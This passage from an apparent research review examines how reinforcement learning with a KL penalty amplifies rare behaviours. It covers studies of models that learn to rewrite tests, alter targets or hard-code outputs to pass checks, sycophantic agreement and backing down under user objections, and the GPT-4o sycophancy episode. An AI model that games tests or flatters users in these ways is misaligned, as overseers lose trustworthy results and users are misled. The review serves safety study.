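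The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the shortfall. By the odds rule, runs with the same β and the same reward gap should multiply the target's odds by the same factor. For the unmodified Qwen2-7B, that factor was about 27,000. The reward gap was between 0.5 and 1 in every run, so even if Qwen2-7B had the largest gap and Qwen3-1.7B the smallest, the same β would have allowed Qwen3-1.7B a factor of at least 165 and a final rate of at least 44%. Unless the runs used different penalties, Qwen3-1.7B stopped well short of what the penalty allowed, most likely because it sampled the line too rarely.

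A reward that gives partial credit can help with this. Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the answer into the target. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B then reached 48.8% instead of 10%, but Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7%. The copy of Qwen3-1.7B with the raised starting rate produced the exact line less often with partial credit than with the all-or-nothing score. Near misses already scored well, so the model had less to gain from getting the line exactly right.

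They repeated the comparison on one problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of 128 samples before training. Reinforcement learning with a sparse reward raised this rate to 10.2%. A reward that gave partial credit for five intermediate steps, judged by another language model, raised it to 92.2%. When SFT first raised the starting rate to 26.6%, training with either reward raised it to about 86%.

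So there is no fixed starting rate above which a behavior is learned. A starting rate of 3.5% was enough to learn the film line from a sparse reward, but 3.9% was not enough for the math problem. (With 128 samples, 3.9% is only five correct answers, so the true rate is uncertain.) Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviors with vanishing support in the starting model. Their results support this for starting rates of around half a percent and up, but the models that started at 0.00% stayed there even with partial credit. On the math problem, the suppressed copy never found the correct answer, although its average reward climbed to about 0.6, the most an incorrect answer could earn.

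For reward hacking, this suggests that rare exploits are easier to learn when weaker versions of them also increase the reward. If the reward requires all ten tests to pass, a program that hard-codes the output for only one may get no reward. A reward model, however, scores every answer on a continuous scale, so slightly more flattery can get a slightly higher score. Training can therefore move gradually toward a degree of flattery that the reference model almost never shows.

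Clay and colleagues also tried random rewards, which favor no answer on average. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on math benchmarks after training on 100 math prompts. A fine-tuned version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, became slightly more certain of its answers, but its accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 86% to about 32%. Clay and colleagues attribute both results to the models collapsing toward answers they already favored. This explanation fits Qwen better than OLMo, which already answered 86% of the word problems correctly and so should have become more accurate.

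### When the most common behavior loses

In these experiments only one behavior earned the full reward, but when several behaviors can earn it, they compete. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining small language models from scratch, so they knew which styles of answer were in each model's training data. For nearly all the models, that data combined general mathematical text with one or more of three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM solves each problem with a Python function that has a standard name, OpenMathInstruct1 uses code inside special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. These differences let the researchers identify the style of each answer.

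They then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They mainly used PPO, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three styles switched to writing almost only TinyGSM code within the first pass over the training problems. Its accuracy rose most during the switch. However, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 samples fell slightly by the end.

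None of these styles is a reward hack, but the study is useful here because it measures the starting rates and varies the KL penalty. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those with a coefficient of 0.001. Raising the coefficient tenfold, to 0.01, preserved some ordinary-language answers, but TinyGSM still became the dominant style, and final accuracy was about the same.

The style that started out most common did not always win. One 150-million-parameter model, whose pretraining data included four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, initially gave 62% of its answers in that dataset's style and 28% in the TinyGSM style. It still converged on the TinyGSM style, which was more accurate. A model can choose a style before it knows whether the answer will be right, so each style's effective reward is its average accuracy. Under the odds rule, at β = 0.001, an advantage of one percentage point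 in accuracy multiplies a style's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which far outweighs a twofold lead. At β = 0.01, the same advantage multiplies them by only 2.7, which is consistent with a second style surviving under the stronger penalty.

Training didn't always converge on the more accurate style either. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the copies of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining from four to eight, the model started with a mix of styles similar to the four-copy model's, and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but training converged on OpenMathInstruct1. The eight-copy model ended up less accurate than the four-copy model, and it deteriorated further near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode but don't establish its cause. In other runs, models gained more from reinforcement learning when their pretraining had included more copies of TinyGSM. A style that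 appears more often in pretraining may therefore improve faster during reinforcement learning and overtake one that was more accurate at the start.

Model size also changed the outcome. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets converged on ordinary language, even though that style was the least common at the start and TinyGSM was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language, while the smaller one relied on simple code.

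The outcome also depended on the algorithm. GRPO also converged on one style but was less stable. In one run, it switched from ordinary language to TinyGSM partway through, and accuracy dropped temporarily. Expert iteration, which collects correct answers and repeatedly fine-tunes the original pretrained model on them, produced only a mild shift between styles. This is closer to the filtered model of the previous section, which keeps correct answers in their original proportions.

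### Seeding a hack through supervised fine-tuning

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a real reward hack. Their task is based on the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives a problem file and a test file, and returns edited versions of both. It earns the proxy reward if the test passes. The model can solve the task honestly by filling in a valid expression, or hack it by changing the target to a number it can reach or rewriting the test so that it always passes. Because the original problem is simple arithmetic, the researchers can check exactly which answers are hacks.

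They first applied GRPO directly to eight open models they describe as instruction-tuned. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the actual task even though they could have cheated.

The researchers then added an SFT stage before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. The filter didn't remove successful hacks because they also passed the test. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, or roughly 190, were hacks.

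After this SFT, the models still almost never hacked, but several soon learned to during reinforcement learning. Hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90% during training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had learned to hack before. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most probable token and 85.0% of the time under ordinary sampling. When the researchers removed the hacks from the SFT data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on this model, hacking stayed near zero, which shows that the few bad examples were responsible rather than SFT in general.

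Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked throughout training, and the hacking rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training might explain why these models resisted hacking, but they didn't test this.

The experiment supports the idea that the starting probability matters, but the evidence is incomplete. The paper describes the hacking rate after SFT only as nearly zero, so we can't relate each model's outcome to a measured starting rate. If the models had copied the 1.2% rate in their SFT data, a batch of 32 problems with eight answers each would have contained about three hacks, which is plenty to reinforce. The paper also doesn't give a KL coefficient or compare runs with and without a penalty. The result therefore shows how a few hacks in the SFT data can lead to hacking under reinforcement learning, but not how much a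 KL penalty would have slowed it.

GRPO may make these hacks grow especially fast. Its usual formula subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four out of eight answers pass, each passing answer gets a weight of 1, but if only one passes, it gets 2.6. A model that has learned from o4-mini to hack when it can't find a solution will hack mostly on problems where its other attempts fail, so its successful hacks will tend to get large weights.

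Khalifa and colleagues built SFT sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and trained three models of about 3 billion parameters. Hacking started latest with the 5% set in every model. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three sets. With the 5% set, Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With the other two sets, both Qwen models leveled off at 45% to 52%.

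The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B's hack rate stayed below 20% after SFT on a set with roughly 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% after SFT on one with 100 hacks among 2,000. The larger set also had far more honest solutions, which may have helped the model succeed honestly more often, leaving fewer failures for hacks to replace. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-3B hacked about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19% after SFT on data with 5% hacks, so the honest examples may have reduced hacking more than the dishonest ones increased it.

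The SFT data may also have determined which hack the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on examples of o4-mini rewriting the test, and it rewrote the test in more than 99.9% of its own hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack without SFT, left the test alone and changed the target in all of its hacks. Both methods earned the same reward. The models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT data.

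As hacking increased, some models stopped producing correct solutions they had previously been able to find. At the exact optimum, honest and dishonest answers that both pass would instead keep their original ratio on each problem. One likely reason the hack displaced honest solutions is that rewriting the test takes nearly the same text for every problem, while each honest solution requires a new calculation.

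### Why a trait can spread across tasks

The hacking also carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of the trained models on general programming problems from HumanEval and showed them a few of the tests. A smaller language model judged which of the solutions that passed these visible tests were cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share judged to be cheating rose from 4% before any training to 41% after SFT and reinforcement learning on Countdown. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after SFT to 17% after reinforcement learning. The judge agreed with human labels moderately to substantially, so the exact rates are uncertain. The models had mostly learned to rewrite tests on Countdown, but they hard-coded answers on HumanEval, which suggests that what carried over was more general than one trick.

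Whether a trait spreads depends on both its starting rate and how often it increases reward across all the training tasks. In the sycophancy experiment by Soubki and colleagues, models came to follow almost every wrong suggestion if the suggestions in their training were right at least half the time. When the training suggestions were right only 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the model's answers by the end. These runs used no KL penalty. The paper plots only the change in sycophancy from the start of training, so the starting level is unclear, but it can't explain the difference because every run started from the same model.

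They also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on math problems with a KL penalty of β = 0.02. Before training, they chose 15 features of its internal activity to track, all active in at least 10% of answers. Training generally strengthened features that had been more active in correct answers and weakened those more active in wrong ones. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of 20 updates. A light penalty therefore didn't stop training from strengthening traits that accompany correct answers, but without a run at β = 0 we can't tell how much it reduced the effect.

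Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such effects developed by researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find which pressures favor a misaligned trait and address the cause.

Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model works out what will score well and does that, whatever the task.

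A simple count shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a run samples 100,000 answers, split evenly across its environments. Each environment has its own trick, which appears in 1% of answers there, and a general strategy appears in 0.1% of answers everywhere. With 10 environments, each trick appears about 100 times, and so does the general strategy in total. With 1,000 environments, each trick appears only about once, but the general strategy still appears about 100 times. If what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others, the general strategy then has a large advantage, although it is ten times rarer than the local trick in every environment.

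In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can still become dominant from a lower prior probability if training is varied enough. The boundary where it becomes dominant is roughly a straight line when prior and variety are both on logarithmic scales, so variety must grow by about the same factor for each tenfold drop in the prior. If large training runs behave this way, a low rate of reward-seeking on each task is less reassuring than a low rate of a trick that works on only one task.

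## Does sycophancy grow under KL-regularized training?

Sycophancy may be a reward hack that the KL penalty misses. Agreeing with someone is ordinary text, so a reference model may do it often, and human raters may reward it. Experiments support both parts of this argument, but with large exceptions. Base models are influenced by claims in the prompt, but they mostly keep their answer when a user merely objects to it. Reward models score agreement above correction on many false claims, but they score correction higher on most. Some forms of sycophancy grew in the training runs that researchers have tracked, but the published accounts generally omit the strength of the KL penalty, so we can't tell how much it limited that growth.

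### The dispute over base models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models prompts in which a user states a view on politics, philosophy or language research and then asks for the model's opinion. Large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the questions about language research on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Among OpenAI's models, only the later, instruction-tuned ones clearly sided with the user. The same year, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in base models with 62 billion or more parameters, and found that instruction tuning increased it.

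Those models are now old, but recent studies still disagree. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Genadi and colleagues found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon about half their answers when challenged. Gupta and colleagues concluded that base models "barely cave". Blank and colleagues found that giving in grows mainly during preference training.

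Yao and colleagues argue that much of this conflict arises because researchers use "sycophancy" for two behaviors with different origins. A model may go along with a claim already in the prompt, or it may answer and then back down when the user objects. This distinction doesn't explain all of the conflict, since Perez and nostalgebraist got different results when they used the same kind of question on different companies' models.

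### Following a claim in the prompt

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five open model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. They could follow OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 through each stage of training, and for the other families they compared the base model with the released one.

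They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and read off the probability of each letter. The key cases are questions that the model answers correctly by itself, followed by a claim for a wrong option. For these, they measured

$$\text{firmness} = \ln\frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{claimed})}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{firmness} - \ln\frac{p(\text{correct}\mid\text{claim})}{p(\text{claimed}\mid\text{claim})}$$

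Firmness is the correct option's lead over the wrong one before anyone claims the wrong one is right, and push is how much of that lead the claim removes. The answer flips when the claimed option becomes the most probable, which can happen only if the push is at least as large as the firmness. Suppose a model gives the correct option 60% and the wrong one 20%, a firmness of ln(60/20) ≈ 1.1. A push of 1.5 flips the answer. If the model instead gives them 95% and 1%, a firmness of ln(95/1) ≈ 4.6, the same push leaves the correct option well ahead.

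Earlier studies mostly reported how often answers change, which mixes how firmly a model holds its answer with how strongly a claim pushes it. Post-training (all the training after pretraining) made the models in this study two to twenty times as firm, although their accuracy rose by only a few points on three of the four question sets. The released models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when a claim appeared in the prompt, but the claim didn't push them any less. A developer who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the models less sycophantic.

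Every base model already followed claims to some extent and ranked sources in nearly the same order as its released version. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons between sources or wordings, such as a professor versus a stranger who is usually wrong. Across all models and question sets, the base and released versions agreed on the direction of the difference in 196 of 200 cases.

Much of this effect comes from mentioning an option at all, rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. Compared with a bare mention, the user's opinion multiplied the odds of the claimed option by about 2.7 in the base models (one unit of log-odds) and by about 7 to 55 in the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral (two to four units). The models built on Llama 3.1 stayed close to their base model. So pretraining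 produces some deference to the user, and some post-training recipes increase it a great deal.

A push matters for reinforcement learning even when it doesn't change which answer is most probable, because training samples answers instead of always taking the top one. If a question has only two options and the correct one leads by 4.6, the model picks the wrong one 1% of the time. If a user's claim produces a push of 3 toward the wrong option, within the range that Yao and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1, the model picks it 17% of the time. A reward gap of 2β in favor of agreement would raise this to 60% at the optimum. Without the claim, the same gap would raise the wrong answer's probability only from 1% to 7%.

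The KL penalty doesn't discourage the first step of this increase, from 1% to 17%, because it compares the trained model with the reference model on the same prompt, which includes the user's claim. It therefore doesn't penalize deference that the claim already produces in the reference model.

### Backing down when the user objects

To study the second behavior, Yao and colleagues let the model answer and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or an alternative. They divided the questions into fifths by firmness to compare models that had been equally sure of their answers.

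The base models mostly kept their correct answers. When those answers are grouped into fifths by firmness, the base models abandoned almost none in the firmest fifth and at most 20% in each of the others, except for Qwen2.5's two least firm fifths. The OLMo 2 base model is excluded because it stopped answering with a letter at this point. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model at each level of firmness.

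Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models changed their answers to 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage of post-training, and the released Llama 3.1 and Mistral models changed nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a model weighing evidence would give up firmly held answers less readily. Qwen2.5 shows that post-training needn't have this effect. Its released model changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers and resisted the user more than its base model did.

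The behavior appears early in post-training. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model backed down under the bare objection more than any other checkpoint, and the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), reduced the rate. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In OLMo 2, the rate increased at every stage (SFT, DPO and the final release).

These results cover short exchanges in which the model answers with a single letter. Models that reason at length before answering, or that face repeated pressure, could behave differently. Claims in the prompt swayed Llama 3.1 at 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 at 72 billion about as much as they swayed the smaller versions.

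### What this means for the reference model

In most of these models, post-training introduced the tendency to back down. The simple version of the argument, that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can't prevent sycophancy because pretraining favors it, is therefore wrong about backing down in those models. It is partly right about following a claim in the prompt.

The penalty still offers little protection against backing down, because its reference is usually the SFT model. Suppose that on one question, the base model gives in to an objection 5% of the time and the SFT model 50% of the time. A policy that gives in 60% of the time must diverge from the base model by at least 1.1 nats, but from the SFT model by as little as 0.02. Using the base model as the reference would penalize this habit more, but it would also penalize everything useful the model learned from SFT.

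The Tülu 3 result shows that a habit can start at a high rate without growing during training. DPO's formula comes from the same KL-regularized objective as reinforcement learning, with the starting model as the reference, so it also discourages movement away from the SFT model. DPO reduced backing down in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2. The most likely explanation is that the preference data, or something else in the two recipes, rewarded different behavior. Yao and colleagues measured finished models, so they can't identify what caused the difference. They also don't report the penalty strength for any stage.

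### Why raters' choices can reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this reward in the data that Anthropic used to train its assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons and had GPT-4 label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those labels. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

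Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters also preferred truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that a response would be preferred by more than about six percentage points.

An effect of that size can still matter. Under the reward model's formula, winning 56% of comparisons corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24 points. With β = 0.1, this gap multiplies a behavior's odds by 11, so a model that agreed with a false claim 10% of the time would do so 55% of the time at the optimum. But when the user is wrong, a correction earns the reward for truthfulness, so the net reward can favor either agreeing or correcting.

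*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated cases where agreement was appropriate from those where it wasn't. A language model graded how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and judged whether the claim was valid. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable answer in a pair was preferred than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

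| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where the user is right, which counts against the idea that people simply like flattery. Chatbot Arena is the exception in the last column. Its voters favored agreeable answers most when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships.

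Even reasonable preferences could lead to sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that comparisons with many valid claims may teach a reward model to associate agreement in general with reward. The model would then overrate agreement with false claims, although no rater had favored it.

### From biased choices to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues work out when raters' choices produce a reward gap in favor of agreement. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it directly, because comparing two agreeing answers reveals nothing about how either ranks against a correction. For a prompt $x$ that contains a false claim, they define the raters' bias as

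$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the reference model. If the raters' choices fit the reward model's formula exactly, and the reward model learns them perfectly, then the average reward gap equals $B(x)$.

The average is over log-odds, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are such crude flattery that they lose 99% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 points lower than that of the corrections. The average can mislead here too, since strong optimization would avoid the crude flattery and favor the more plausible kind.

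Real choices won't fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is at least $B(x) - \varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting these comparisons and the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the gap could be as much as 0.22 smaller than the bias. That would nearly cancel the 0.24 gap in the earlier example, so a weak bias among raters doesn't guarantee a biased reward.

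Raters may prefer agreement with a false claim because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they believe the claim themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is more likely to share the misconception. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, since its voters are real users of the platform. But the three data sets also differ in their prompts, instructions and raters, so comparing them doesn't test the conjecture.

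Independent raters can also prefer the wrong answer. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd workers persuasive answers that endorsed them alongside answers that explained the error. The workers had not written the prompts and had no internet access. They usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More careful labeling might help, but raters would still need to know that a correction is true to reward it for that reason.

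### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues also measured the gap in existing reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges one the model has already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 answers with public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

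The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, though the corrections scored higher on most. These proportions were similar for all three reward models, including the largest.

The exact share is uncertain. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different positions, and a reward model might score the more encouraging style higher whether or not the answer agrees with the user. The experiments also didn't control for length. In about a fifth of the listed prompts, the user suggests the correct answer, so agreeing would be right.

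Sharma and colleagues found a similar mixture in the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2. It scored persuasive sycophantic answers above bare corrections 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answers scored higher 45% of the time. This suggests that a reference model that corrects people without explaining why is at greater risk of becoming more sycophantic than one that explains, even if both correct people equally often.

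A reward that favors corrections on most prompts can still increase sycophancy overall. Suppose the reward favors agreement by 2β on 35% of prompts, where the reference model agrees 30% of the time, and favors correction by 2β on the other 65%, where the reference model agrees 10% of the time. At the optimum, agreement rises from 30% to 76% on the first group and falls from 10% to 1.5% on the second, so the overall rate rises from 17% to 28%. Agreement on the second group could fall by at most 10 percentage points, because the model was already correcting 90% of those claims.

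### What happens when models optimize these rewards

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the measured gap predicts a change in behavior. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, then applied best-of-N sampling to an SFT model that had not written the scored answers. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic where it favored correction. This is expected from their covariance identity, but the result also shows that a gap measured on one model's answers can predict how best-of-N sampling affects another's.

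Their evidence from reinforcement learning is much more limited. They compared one SFT model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with one PPO model trained from it. The PPO model was more sycophantic. They don't state the KL weight where they describe the pair, and with only one pair, we can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of other training choices.

Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. The model became more likely to adjust its feedback on a piece of writing to the user's stated opinion of it, and more likely to go along with a user who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. Both forms of sycophancy were already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training contributed too. The paper's description of the experiment doesn't include a KL weight.

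Sharma and colleagues also used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. The chosen answers were less likely to repeat the user's mistake about a poem, whereas reinforcement learning had made Claude 2 more likely to repeat it. The contrast might arise because the starting models differed, or because a reinforcement learning update also changes answers to other prompts. Either way, we can't predict the direction of change from the reward model alone.

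In another experiment, they raised the starting rate of sycophancy by instructing the helpful-only model to be sycophantic. They sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic. A reward model that always preferred truthful answers would have reduced this to about 25%.

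For about a quarter of these misconceptions, the model produced no truthful answer in 4,096 attempts, so even a perfect judge could not pick one. For roughly another half, the model produced a truthful answer but the reward model did not select it. Better rewards would therefore solve much of the problem, but not the part that comes from the model's starting probabilities.

### A controlled experiment with GRPO

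The most controlled training experiment comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who varied only the reward. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO on about 31,000 prompts from real conversations and crowd workers, using another language model to judge responses against a written rubric. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. With help from Claude Opus, they wrote one rubric emphasizing each value and another emphasizing its opposite.

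The rubrics never mentioned sycophancy, but some clearly rewarded it. The social harmony rubric had the judge favor answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics and 37.9% with a neutral rubric. The rate was higher with the rubric that emphasized the value in all 20 pairs, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at six percentage points.

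The difference also grew steadily, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000. Training hadn't leveled off, so a longer run might have produced a larger difference. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

This is good evidence that the reward can change sycophancy in either direction, but it doesn't test the KL penalty. The list of training settings includes no KL weight, and the described objective contains only the usual clipping. The paper also reports no rate for the untrained model, so we can't say whether sycophancy rose from its starting level. The increase is modest given how directly some rubrics rewarded agreement. At the reported batch size, the model saw 16 prompts per step, so the full run covered about half the training set.

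A KL penalty would probably have done little to prevent a change this small. Raising agreement from 36.9% to 39.9% requires a divergence of as little as 0.002 nats. With β = 0.1, this would subtract 0.0002 points from a reward that runs from 0 to 1. The real divergence would be higher because training changes more than agreement.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) uses GRPO to reduce sycophancy by splitting the reward into components. In the first version of the training, the model gained reward early and then collapsed into extremely short answers, while its divergence from the reference model climbed. After the researchers imposed a minimum length, the reward improved while the divergence stayed almost flat and close to zero. The divergence rose clearly with the unusual short-answer exploit, but a small rise in agreement could barely change it.

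The table summarizes the training runs, including the arithmetic experiment by Soubki and colleagues, where the models learned to follow other people's suggestions.

| Study | Sycophancy before reinforcement learning | KL weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, Claude 2 | Already present | Not given with the results | Two forms increased |
| Shapira and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Measured on the SFT model | Not given with the results | Higher after PPO |
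| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Reported from step 10 | None listed | 3.0 points higher than with the opposite rubrics |
| Soubki and colleagues, half-billion-parameter model | Starting level unclear | No penalty | Followed almost every wrong suggestion when training suggestions were right at least half the time |

None of these experiments compares runs that differ only in whether they use a KL penalty. The argument that the penalty does little against sycophancy therefore depends on the exact solution, the measured starting rates, and runs in which the penalty's effect is unknown. A fairly simple direct test would be to measure how often an SFT model agrees with false claims, train it several times with the same reward but different values of β, and compare the increases with what the odds rule predicts.

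### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy growing after a training change is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By OpenAI's count at the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

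OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the likely cause. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company calls this an early assessment and publishes no experiment that isolates the effect of each change.

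A toy calculation shows how changing the mix of rewards can have such a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.3 points higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.5 points higher than corrections. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the total favors corrections by 0.22. If the weights are equal, it favors agreement by 0.10. With the same penalty (β = 0.1) and the same reference model, which agrees 30% of the time, the first mix reduces agreement to 5% at the optimum and the second raises it to 54%.

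OpenAI's account doesn't mention a KL penalty, so we don't know whether the training included one, how strong it was, or which model served as the reference. The episode is evidence that changing the reward can produce sycophancy in a deployed model, but not that it did so despite a KL penalty. OpenAI also didn't publish sycophancy rates from before or after the update.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on similar signals. Its standard small-scale user tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and users in those tests seemed to like the new model. Automated evaluations also looked good, but no evaluation used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,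 OpenAI promised to change its training and the model's instructions to discourage sycophancy. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process.

OpenAI also noted that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found such an effect in a controlled test of 14 models. The models were not trained further, but placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

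A model might rarely agree with users when it sees only a bare question, but agree much more often when it knows who is asking. If developers measure the starting rate only on bare questions, they will underestimate how much sycophancy there is for training to amplify once the prompts include memories and profiles. If the training prompts leave these out, the KL penalty never compares the trained model with the reference model in the setting where people will use it.

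## Do models learn to special-case tests despite the penalty?

Models do learn to special-case tests at the penalty strengths researchers have tried, although most of the evidence concerns tampering with the tests, which is a different way of cheating. Models have learned to tamper in several training runs with a KL penalty, and in one set of runs two models also learned to hard-code expected outputs. Unlike the sycophancy studies, the coding experiments include runs of the same model with and without the penalty. Their main weakness is that researchers often described the hacks to the models first, which made hacking more likely from the start.

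### Special-casing and tampering

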